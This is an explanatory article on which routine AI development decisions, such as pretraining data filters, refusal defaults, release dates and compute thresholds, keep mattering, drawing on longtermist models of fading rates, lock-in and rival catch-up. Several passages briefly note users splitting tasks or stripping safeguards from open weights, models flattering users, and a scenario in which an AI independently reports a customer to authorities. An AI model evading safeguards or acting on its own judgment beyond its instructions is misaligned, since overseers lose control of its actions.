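# Which Routine AI Development Decisions Have Lasting Effects and Which Fade

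## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Routine decisions, meaning those that nobody involved treats as historic, shape much of artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers choose the documents a model learns from, managers pick a launch date, and legislators settle on a number for a statute. Some of these decisions may still affect people's lives decades or centuries from now, while others stop making any difference before the next model comes out. Telling them apart draws on economic history, the history of technology, and the debate over longtermism. *The scope of longtermism*, by the philosopher Thorstad, describes longtermism roughly as the thesis that in a large class of decisions the best thing to do is whatever is best for the long-term future.

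### Four routine decisions

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training a model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a small model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then discarded those above a chosen score and trained a new model on the rest. At a cut-off of 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance, and the team found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities. Someone might think such a filter matters for a century, because the effects of an engineered pandemic would last that long and attackers struggle to restore the missing knowledge. In *Deep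 Ignorance* (2025), filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous text. Another person might think the filter will not matter in two years, because a rival will have trained a stronger model on unfiltered data by then.

Companies also have to decide whether a model that refuses a request should decline flatly, give its reasons, or help with the harmless part. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to think this choice could matter for a century. Customers build software around the refusals they are used to, and new models learn from text that old ones wrote, so a default meant for today's chatbots could govern far more capable systems. A reader quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* thought that freely available models had already made most such rules obsolete, because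 everyone now has a model that will answer anything. The post firmly disagreed, partly on the ground that open models were further behind than rumoured.

A seemingly routine decision, such as when to release a model, might matter for a century if a hurried launch pushes rivals to cut their own safety testing at a time when carelessness could do permanent damage. But if a competitor would have launched something similar within months anyway, the choice of date might no longer matter after two years.

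A law can attach duties to a model according to how much computation went into training it. For example, only developers whose models exceed a threshold might have to report their safety tests. The choice of threshold could matter for a century, because legislatures copy one another and seldom reopen a statute, so it would determine which companies a government can monitor during the most important years. It could just as plausibly stop mattering within two years, if more efficient training methods let developers build equally capable models below the threshold.

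### How companies make and replace models

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model through a huge amount of text, images or audio and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Most of what the model knows comes from this stage. In post-training, developers train it further towards the behaviour they want, such as answering helpfully and declining certain requests. A data filter acts on pretraining and a refusal default mostly on post-training, which affects how easily a company can reverse each decision. Reversing a filter can mean training again from scratch, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, whereas a company can revise a refusal default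 in the next update.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. This written reasoning has improved their results in mathematics, coding and science, and people can read it when they want to check how a model reached its answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This makes a legal threshold that counts only training computation a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

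A company usually writes a model specification, or model spec, which Chan defines in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* as a document that describes intended model behaviour. OpenAI publishes one under that name, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both companies present these texts as provisional. Forethought points out that OpenAI aims its spec at "0-3 months ahead of the present" and that Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways.

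The models themselves don't last much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its examples of language systems. Before the end of the year, all three developers had released newer flagship models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

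The most obvious reason to expect a decision about any single model to soon stop mattering is that models are replaced quickly. That reason is weaker if each new model inherits from the one before. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* refers to "substantial inertia" and forecasts that more intelligent models will work under specs much like those companies write now. Specs have not existed long enough to test this forecast over more than a few years.

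### What counts as an effect

The effect of a decision is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened if it had gone the other way (the counterfactual). Thorstad suggests working out this difference by treating the action as an intervention on the world today, following its causal consequences forwards, and judging how much better or worse they make the future.

Suppose a lab releases a model in March instead of waiting until June. From March to June, people have a model they otherwise wouldn't. After June, they would have had it anyway, so the only remaining effects come from what the early release caused during those three months, such as a rival's rushed response, a customer signing a ten-year contract, or a regulator becoming alarmed.

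Chen and colleagues could observe a counterfactual directly because they trained models in pairs, one with the filter and one without, on the same number of examples. They measured the filter's effect on a model, but nobody can make the same comparison for a filter's effect on the world over the next fifty years. Outsiders often do not even know that a company made the choice. The researcher Stella Biderman complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI had at least disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for its open-weight model, and Anthropic published the experiment by Chen and colleagues five days after the article appeared.

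The choice of baseline also needs care. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) ask how a society or a donor should spend money, and they measure benefits against a status quo in which the money goes to waste. A baseline like that would overstate the benefits of an AI company's decisions. If one laboratory does not release a model, others continue their work, so the right comparison includes what they would have done.

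### Two meanings of washing out

Writers on the long run often say that effects "wash out", and the phrase covers two different things.

Suppose a company's model refuses to give the standard dose of a common painkiller. Users complain, and five months later the next version answers the question. The refusal annoyed users for five months, but it makes no difference after that. A decision's effect fades when the difference it made disappears, either because somebody reverses the decision or because the same thing would have come about anyway. Persistence is how long the difference lasts, and the fading rate is the chance per year that something erases it.

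In an example of Thorstad's, a driver might crash into the person who would otherwise have founded a world government, or into her chief opponent. Either crash could change history for centuries. The driver has no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the good and bad possibilities offset each other in the expected value (each outcome weighted by its probability). This is cancelling out, and it can happen even when the effects are large and long-lasting.

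Learning more about an effect that has faded changes nothing. But an effect that only cancels out in expectation is still to come, so good evidence about its direction could make a choice important even if it had seemed not to matter.

Authors use "washing out" in different ways. Thorstad uses it only for cancelling. He treats the rarity of lasting effects under "rapid diminution", meaning that the probability of a long-run impact falls quickly as the size of the impact grows. Greaves and MacAskill use "washing-out hypothesis" for the idea that expected differences in value between actions shrink with time, fast enough for near-future effects to dominate. Their phrase covers both fading and cancelling, because an expected difference can shrink when the effect fades or when its direction becomes unclear. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models a donor whose information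 about an intervention gets noisier further into the future. That is closer to cancelling, since noise hides an effect without removing it. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, adds that even a justified guess about direction would count for almost nothing over a billion years, because the probabilities compound.

These usages rely on a distinction between judging a decision ex ante, on the information available when someone makes it, and ex post, by its actual effects. According to Greaves and MacAskill, the claim that effects wash out is false ex post, because trivial acts do alter the distant future in ways nobody can foresee. They find the claim much more plausible ex ante, and they accept that it is true of some decisions. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's.

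### Three horizons and four questions

Whether an effect counts as lasting depends on how far ahead one looks. A few years is enough time for several generations of models and perhaps one revision of a law. Greaves and MacAskill use a much longer timescale, with the "far future" beginning about 100 years after the decision.

The period in which AI may come to do most of the work that people do now lies between the two. Its date is unknown, and the scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from stagnation to faster progress. This period deserves separate treatment because a decision may only have to survive until then, rather than for centuries unaided, if the arrangements people make then turn out to be durable. Greaves and MacAskill describe the general pattern in terms of persistent states, which the world tends not to leave for an extremely long time once it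 enters them. An act that shifts the odds between a better and a worse persistent state therefore has long-lasting effects. Entering such a state is an example of lock-in, a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run.

Four questions decide a given case:

- Would it have happened anyway? The more an outcome depended on the decision, the greater its contingency.
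- How long does the difference last? A small early choice can last when a process shows path dependence, meaning that where it ends up depends on what happened near the start. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built a model around the yearly chance that a difference disappears.
- How much does the difference matter while it lasts?
- Can anyone know whether it is for the better?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one team's decision determines how models across the industry refuse requests. The difference would last 20 years and do 100 units of good or harm a year, with a 60% chance of good and a 40% chance of harm. The expected effect is 0.1 × 20 × 100 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 40 units. If competitors would have arrived at the same practice after one year, the difference lasts only that year and the expected effect drops to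 2 units. If good and harm are equally likely, the expected effect is zero, although the actual effect could still be 2,000 units in either direction. Because the factors are multiplied, a value near zero for one of them makes the expected effect small even when another is high.

### How many decisions have long-run stakes

Philosophers disagree about how often the long run should settle a choice. Cotton-Barratt (2021), in *Everyday longtermism*, applies longtermist reasoning to voting, teaching and conversation at dinner parties. He proposes that people pursue proxy goals instead of trying to trace consequences over centuries. These goals should be good for the long term in expectation, broad enough to apply in many situations, and still worth pursuing if people get them slightly wrong. His favourite is better decision-making, pursued within the limits of commonsense morality. One example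 is a tech manager who encourages her team to "do things properly, and for the right reasons" instead of chasing short-term results. He also speculates that small choices deserve attention because people looking for ways to do good will already have taken the large opportunities but may have missed very good small ones.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out a bolder argument, which they credit to Cotton-Barratt. Economic growth, education, norms of tolerance and many other variables each make some difference to the far future. The reasons to think more growth is good in the long run are unlikely to balance exactly against the reasons to think it is bad. Nearly every choice slightly affects at least one of these variables. For example, a nutritious breakfast makes for a more productive morning and very slightly more growth. If the future is vast enough,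 the long-run effect of that extra growth outweighs the pleasure of the meal.

Greaves and Tarsney call this argument "suggestive but inconclusive", because it depends on how large the long-run stakes are. If the best work on preventing human extinction does 10 or 100 times as much good as the best near-term charity, a breakfast's small long-run effect may well matter less than its taste. If the ratio is ten billion or more, it may not, and they see no reliable way to determine the ratio. The argument also requires only that growth matter in one direction or the other, but someone choosing between breakfasts has to know whether growth makes the long-run future better or worse.

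Thorstad argues that long-run benefits outweigh short-run effects only in special cases. He asks how often the best option has expected long-run benefits greater than the expected short-run effects, good or bad, of every available option. His example of a decision that may meet this test is the United States Congress's decision to fund a search for dangerous asteroids, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across for some $70 million. He argues that most decisions fail the test because their effects rarely last, it is hard to foresee whether those effects will be good or bad, and people often do not notice their best options. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, calls the decisions that pass "rare exceptions".

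Routine decisions about AI fall somewhere between the breakfast and the asteroid search. Greaves and Tarsney count AI regulation, which would include setting a computing threshold, among the few situations that the standard argument for longtermism already covers. An engineer setting the cut-off for a data filter has a much narrower choice, perhaps between 0.93 and 0.95, but it directly affects a technology that the same argument treats as a danger to humanity's survival. Cotton-Barratt guesses that everyday longtermism has very little leverage over the next decade or two, which complicates his case here because AI's decisive period may come within that time. Thorstad would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the cut-off will matter in a hundred years. They would have to show that this particular filter's effect lasts and that its direction is foreseeable.

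## How the fading rate decides the long-run stakes

Suppose a legislature is about to vote on a law that would make AI developers report their safety tests. According to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022), the vote matters in the long run only if a world with the law is better than a world without it (importance), somebody can change the odds that it passes (tractability), the law stays in force once enacted (persistence), and the country would have gone without such a law for a long time if the vote had failed (complement persistence). The complement is the state of affairs that the action replaced.

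People easily forget complement persistence because they can observe only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. If a law stays on the books for fifty years, but the next legislature would have passed it two years later anyway, the original vote made a difference for two years, though it is easy to credit it with all fifty. Looking at which laws have survived doesn't correct this mistake, because a law's survival doesn't show how soon someone else would have passed it.

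Even the effects of human extinction may fade. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of one day settling this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if extinction were certain to leave the region empty.

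### The formula

The simpler of Tarsney's two models supposes that humanity stays on Earth and that civilisation is worth the same amount every year. The expected value of trying to make a lasting difference is then

EV = p · v · ∫ e^(−rt) dt

with the integral running from t = 0 to a final date T. Here p is the amount by which the attempt raises the probability that the world is in the better state at the start, and v is how much better that state is per year. The fading rate is r, t is time in years, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has erased the difference by time t. Tarsney sets T at 500 million years, roughly the earliest point at which the Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. He also starts the clock 1,000 years from now, because he wants to count only the far future, but the algebra works equally well for a clock that starts today.

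He calls the events that erase a difference "exogenous nullifying events". A negative one ends the good state, as when a new government repeals the reporting law. A positive one creates the good state where it was missing, as when legislators who rejected the law pass it after a scandal. In both cases, the country ends up in the same position whichever way the original vote went. The fading rate adds the two kinds together, which is how complement persistence enters the formula. "Exogenous" means only that the events do not depend on the choice under study, so a war that a civilisation starts against itself still counts.

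When T is far enough away, the integral is very close to 1/r, so the formula simplifies to about p · v / r. Here 1/r is the average time the difference lasts, which is ten years at a fading rate of 0.1 a year. Halving the rate doubles the value.

### The million-dollar example

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research into pandemics that might end civilisation. The public health spending, on programmes such as vitamin A supplements at roughly $3,000 per life saved, yields about 10,000 healthy years of life.

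Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. In a footnote to the journal version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he calculates that $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of labour, or two trillionths of the total. Spending $1 million on the research would therefore raise the chance of survival by p = 2×10⁻¹⁴, or two in a hundred trillion. He chose this figure, and most of his others, to be unfavourable to the long-run option.

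If humanity stays on Earth, he sets v at 6 billion healthy years per year. Multiplying p by v gives 0.00012 of a healthy year for each year the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from the supplements, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average. So the research does more good than the supplements only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year.

In Tarsney's other model, people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and he assumes an average of 300 million people per star, so the longer a difference lasts, the more people it affects each year. The research is the better choice in this model if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years or so.

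The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the supplements, on Tarsney's figures.

| Fading rate per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

A tenfold cut in the fading rate makes the research ten times as valuable if people stay on Earth, but can make it 10,000 times as valuable with space settlement. Even with settlement, exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth, so at a fading rate of 0.00001, nearly all the value arrives within the first one or two million years.

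At a fading rate of 0.01, a difference lasts a century on average, which would be remarkably long for the effect of a refusal default or a data filter. Yet in the table, the long-run option at that rate is worth about a millionth as much as the short-run one. Tarsney expects reforms of institutions and values to fade faster than protection against extinction, because people can undo them more easily or achieve them later anyway.

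### Larger p and uncertain r

The value of the research is proportional to p, and other estimates of p are much higher. Tarsney cites Todd's estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of 10⁻⁷ per million dollars. With that p, the threshold for r in the Earth-only formula rises from 0.000000012 to 0.06 a year. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. Someone drafting an AI law may have a far larger p, perhaps a one-in-ten chance of settling what a clause says, but the v of a clause is usually far smaller than the v of human survival.

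Nobody knows r either, and accounting for that uncertainty greatly raises the expected value of the long-run option. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as 0.000001. That gives a one-in-a-million chance of the last value in the table, 47 million, which alone makes the research worth about 47 times as much as the supplements. The possibility of higher fading rates can't bring the average below that, because in this model the research is worth roughly nothing at worst.

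Tarsney is uneasy about winning the argument this way. The research is extremely unlikely to make any difference, and most of its value depends on further improbable assumptions, so the joint probability might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide a choice. He suggests a rough test: ignore the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how large that probability must be before the choice flips. Someone who accepts a p of 10⁻⁷ and finds settlement and slow fading more likely than not might have to ignore 10⁻⁸ or more. That is much less troubling than 10⁻¹⁸, but the difference comes entirely from inputs that reasonable people disagree about. One reviewer of the paper put the probability of some of its more ambitious space scenarios as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

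### A race between fading and lock-in

A routine AI decision could avoid these extremes if its effect only had to survive until a lock-in event, such as the founding of institutions that advanced AI then enforces indefinitely. The following calculation, made for this reference with assumed rates, illustrates how likely an effect is to last until then.

Say that lock-in arrives at a constant rate of h a year, and that something erases the effect at a constant rate of r a year, independently of lock-in. The chance that lock-in comes in a short interval dt at time t is h · e^(−ht) · dt. The chance that the effect is still there at that time is e^(−rt). Multiplying these and adding up over all future times gives

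∫ h · e^(−(h+r)t) dt = h / (h + r)

In other words, lock-in and erasure are in a race, and the chance that lock-in comes first is its share of the combined rate.

If h is 0.05, the average wait for lock-in is 20 years. An effect with r = 1, which lasts about a year on average, has a chance of 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, of still being present at lock-in. With r = 0.1 the chance is 33%, and with r = 0.01 it is 83%. Making the effect ten times more durable again, at r = 0.001, adds only 15 percentage points, because the effect was already likely to outlast the wait.

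But if lock-in lowers the fading rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, an effect with a one-in-three chance of reaching lock-in lasts more than 3,300 years on average, compared with ten years if lock-in never comes. Almost all of that average comes from the cases where the effect reaches lock-in.

### Where the simple race goes wrong

The rate of lock-in is unlikely to be constant. In August 2025, Forethought cited forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus of a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. These are equivalent to constant rates of about 0.07 and 0.03 a year, so the forecasters evidently expected the chance per year to be higher in the first two decades than afterwards. Such AI might also arrive without locking anything in, which is a reason to set h lower than these rates.

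A delay before lock-in becomes possible matters most for short-lived effects. If no lock-in can happen for the next five years, the 5% chance at r = 1 drops to about 0.03%, while the 83% chance at r = 0.01 only drops to 79%. The formula also assumes that lock-in eventually happens. If there is only an even chance that it ever does, every result halves.

The fading rate can change too. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a case in which a government entrenches itself for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then uses the twenty to secure forty. At a constant rate of 0.1 per year, an arrangement has about a 0.005% chance of surviving a century. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves every decade, the chance of survival never falls below about 14%. Something similar could happen in AI if each generation of models made inherited behaviour harder to remove.

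Sometimes the rate only appears to fall. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) shows that when a thing has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, every year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, even if the thing itself becomes no sturdier. Suppose a company practice is equally likely to have a fading rate of 1 or of 0.01. If it survives five years, the probability that it has the lower rate is over 99%. Ord adds that the effect fails in the long run if the true rate is certain to be above some minimum. For instance, if every practice had to change whenever a company replaced its models, a practice's survival for a few years would be much weaker evidence that it will last.

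Because of the same uncertainty, the chance of reaching lock-in has to be calculated by working out h/(h + r) at each possible rate and averaging the results. For that company practice, this gives 44%, while putting the average rate of 0.505 into the formula gives only 9%. An effect that will probably fade quickly can therefore still be worth attention if there is a real chance that it will last.

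The weakest assumption is probably that fading and lock-in are independent. Faster AI progress would bring lock-in closer, but it would also replace models and overturn rules more quickly. If both rates rise tenfold, the chance of reaching lock-in stays the same, because only their ratio matters. So expecting advanced AI soon is not by itself a reason to think today's decisions are more likely to last until it arrives. Lock-in might also erase the effects of earlier decisions, if the people designing the new institutions start from scratch. With an even chance of that, the 33% for r = 0.1 becomes 17%. Some decisions also affect h itself, such as a law that slows AI development.

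### Arriving sooner or ending up somewhere else

An effect can last for the rest of history and still be worth fairly little. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value humanity achieves at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. He then calculates how much area various idealised changes would add. In the table, τ is the length of humanity's future, v₀ is the value per year today, v₁ is the value per year at the end, and v̄ is the average value per year over the whole period. The formulas assume that the date of humanity's end stays the same, and those for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes.

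| Change | What happens to the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything comes d years earlier | (v₁ − v₀) · d |
| Speed-up | All later progress runs g times as fast | (v₁ − v̄) · (1 − 1/g) · τ |
| Gain | Every later year is better by a fixed amount a | a · τ |
| Enhancement | Every later year is g times as good | (g − 1) · v̄ · τ |

Only the value of an advancement does not grow with τ. If humanity stayed a year ahead of schedule until the end, it would gain just one more year at the final level in exchange for a year at today's level. That could be a good trade if life at the end is much better than now. But if progress also brings the end forward, say by hastening an invention that kills everyone, humanity doesn't get the extra year. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, compares bringing both progress and the end forward to skipping a good early track on an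 album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

Many apparent gains and enhancements turn out to be advancements. A scientific discovery improves life from then on, but usually somebody else would have made it later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks whoever started it probably only brought it forward. Complement persistence fails in these cases, which Ord regards as a serious challenge to most proposals for permanent improvement. He sees better prospects in preventing irreversible losses and in improving humanity's guiding values before they become locked in. He estimates that if humanity could otherwise last a million years, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of surviving near-term dangers by one part in a million. He thinks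 raising the chance of survival by that much is far easier.

At first sight, releasing an AI model in March instead of June advances one technology by three months. Having good safety tests ready before the capabilities they are meant to check would instead be what Ord calls differential progress, in which some kinds of progress move ahead relative to others. He thinks this can change the direction of history as well as its timing.

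A head start can also change the long-run future if lock-in occurs during it. Suppose legislators pass a reporting law three years before anyone else would have, and nobody repeals it. With h at 0.05, there is about a 14% chance that lock-in occurs within those three years, when the law would otherwise not have existed. For a three-month head start, the chance is about 1%.

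## Effects that others would have produced or soon undo

An effect often fades because somebody else does the same thing a little later. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. If Bell had given up the year before, the telephone would probably still have appeared at about the same time.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention depends heavily on existing knowledge and less on any one inventor. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton counted 264 such cases, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. He thought that other researchers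 would usually have made even the discoveries with one known discoverer, had they not dropped the problem when they saw the answer published.

Neither list can show how common simultaneous discovery is, because both leave out discoveries that only one person made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated the problem with a model in which 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples. By chance alone, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is close to Merton's counts. But about 368 apples will have one hand on them, and another 368 will have none. So Merton's counts are compatible with a world in which 58% of discoveries had a single discoverer and many possible discoveries were missed. Price's model is limited, though, because it gives each person only one try, while researchers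 who miss a discovery can try again later.

It can also take decades for someone else to make the same discovery. Henry Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781 but never published it, and Georg Ohm published the same law in 1827. Simultaneous discovery is also better evidence that a capability would have arrived anyway than that people would have used it the same way. Two people invented the telephone, for example, but they wouldn't necessarily have built the same telephone network.

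### How far apart developers are now

AI developers tend to catch up with each other within months. Most measurements of this gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

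Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index built by the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the average lag in the first months of 2026 was four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports the UK AI Security Institute's own hacking tests, put the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

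Some of the variation comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

A decision's effect can last longer or shorter than these lags. It can last longer because followers learn from leaders, for instance by training on their models' answers, so a delay by the leader might also have delayed them. It can be shorter because the nearest rival is often another closed developer. AISI reports that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, both in April 2026. If Anthropic had scrapped its model, GPT-5.5 would still have made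 a similar jump that month.

Two models with equal scores can also differ in price. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, came out five months after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had similar results on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A release that only matches an older model can still make the ability available to many more people.

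### An advance published six months early

Suppose a team finds a way to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, and publishes it in January. If the team had kept quiet, a rival would have published the same method in July.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so after a year developers need about a sixth of the computation to get the same result. At that pace, the computation needed halves every 4.6 months (log 2 / log 6 = 0.387 years). Suppose someone publishes a method in January that halves the computation, and others would have published it in July. Developers who adopt it in January are about 4.6 months further along than they would otherwise have been, until the difference disappears in July. A method that saved only 10% of the computation would put them about three weeks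 ahead for the same six months.

Any effect that lasts beyond July has to come from what people did with the lead. If researchers used the savings to run experiments earlier than they otherwise would have, some of the lead remains as what Ord calls an advancement. Lock-in also has about a 2.5% chance of happening during those six months, at the 5% yearly rate assumed earlier.

In practice, the team would not know when a rival would publish. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody else would have found the method within six months, and a 20% chance that nobody would have found it for five years. The expected head start is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years, and the unlikely case accounts for one year of that. The chance that lock-in arrives during the head start rises to about 6%. An unusual idea that few others are working on therefore deserves more thought before publication than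 an obvious next step, even if the obvious step saves more computation.

### What competition leaves to the designer

Competition can undo a decision even if no rival deliberately makes the opposite one. Customers leave a product that annoys them, and the company changes it. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) calls this the "core counterargument" to the view that the character of AI models will have a large effect on how well the future goes. It defines character as the stable dispositions that shape how a model acts in ethically significant situations.

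The counterargument is that companies may all end up building much the same model because they want profits, satisfied users, public approval and, in some cases, military contracts. That model would be as helpful as possible, seldom refuse and perhaps flatter its users. Alternatively, companies may let customers set a model's character, which would reduce the designer's choice to a default.

The other part concerns what people tell the model to do. When a task has a checkable answer, a model's character has little effect on its response. Users determined to do something harmful can ignore the model's objections, split the task into innocent-looking pieces or retrain the model. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of a company dividing its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. An AI adviser might influence the decision slightly, but executives would still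 make it, and market forces would matter far more than the adviser.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the choices, but they think the constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. The public cares intensely about some behaviour, such as producing images of child abuse, and hardly at all about what a model says on the foundations of ethics. Users often lack settled aims. Someone who asks for help deciding how to vote might be happy with many sorts of answer, and the designer's choices affect which sort they get. MacAskill and Davidson also expect AI progress to become too fast at some point for the market to weed out choices that put a company at only a slight disadvantage.

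Suppose two companies start out the same size, but one has a feature that makes it lose 1% a year relative to its rival. After ten years it is still about 90% as large. If it lost 30% a year instead, it would be less than 3% as large. A manager who sees customers leaving can drop the feature in the next update, but might never notice a loss of 1%.

The differences between today's models are weaker evidence. They show that companies have had some freedom so far, in a young market, and competition could still erode them. If customers don't force a company to either keep or drop a default, the next person in charge can also reverse it on a whim. The effect lasts only if something else holds the choice in place, such as the expectations users form from the first models they use.

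MacAskill and Davidson also point to situations so rare that the market barely tests how models behave in them. Customers soon find out if a model refuses ordinary medical questions, but not how it would behave in a constitutional crisis, so a company can choose that behaviour with little pressure from sales. In one of their scenarios, an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company notices that somebody has been ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers to a single address. The buyer belongs to a doomsday cult. A model trained only to do its job does nothing, while one trained to act as a good citizen contacts the authorities. The buyer doesn't give the model its instructions, so the argument about determined users doesn't apply either.

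False alarms complicate this case. Suppose the model handles 100 million orders, one of which is truly dangerous, and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 harmless orders. It would then report about 1,000 innocent customers, and the company would hear about it. The argument from rare situations is stronger for behaviour that appears only in the rare case, such as refusing an instruction that almost nobody gives.

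Even then, the choice might last only until the first crisis. MacAskill and Davidson expect people in power to make demands about how AI behaves once it is capable enough to threaten them. A rule that nobody had noticed could be rewritten within weeks of its first use. But if that first use affected the outcome of a crisis, rewriting the rule wouldn't undo the effect.

### Releases that nobody can recall

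An act can be impossible to undo and still make little difference. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or ban users, and anyone can strip out the safeguards. But the effect of the release depends on what people could have downloaded without it.

Suppose attackers carry out one additional serious attack for each month they have some new capability. Weights released now stay on the internet forever, but the release leads to two additional attacks if a rival would have published an equally capable model two months later, and 24 if nobody else would have published one for two years.

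Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how hard it can be to tell which case applies. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the training data and security tasks in post-training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

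Moonshot then measured the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
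|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

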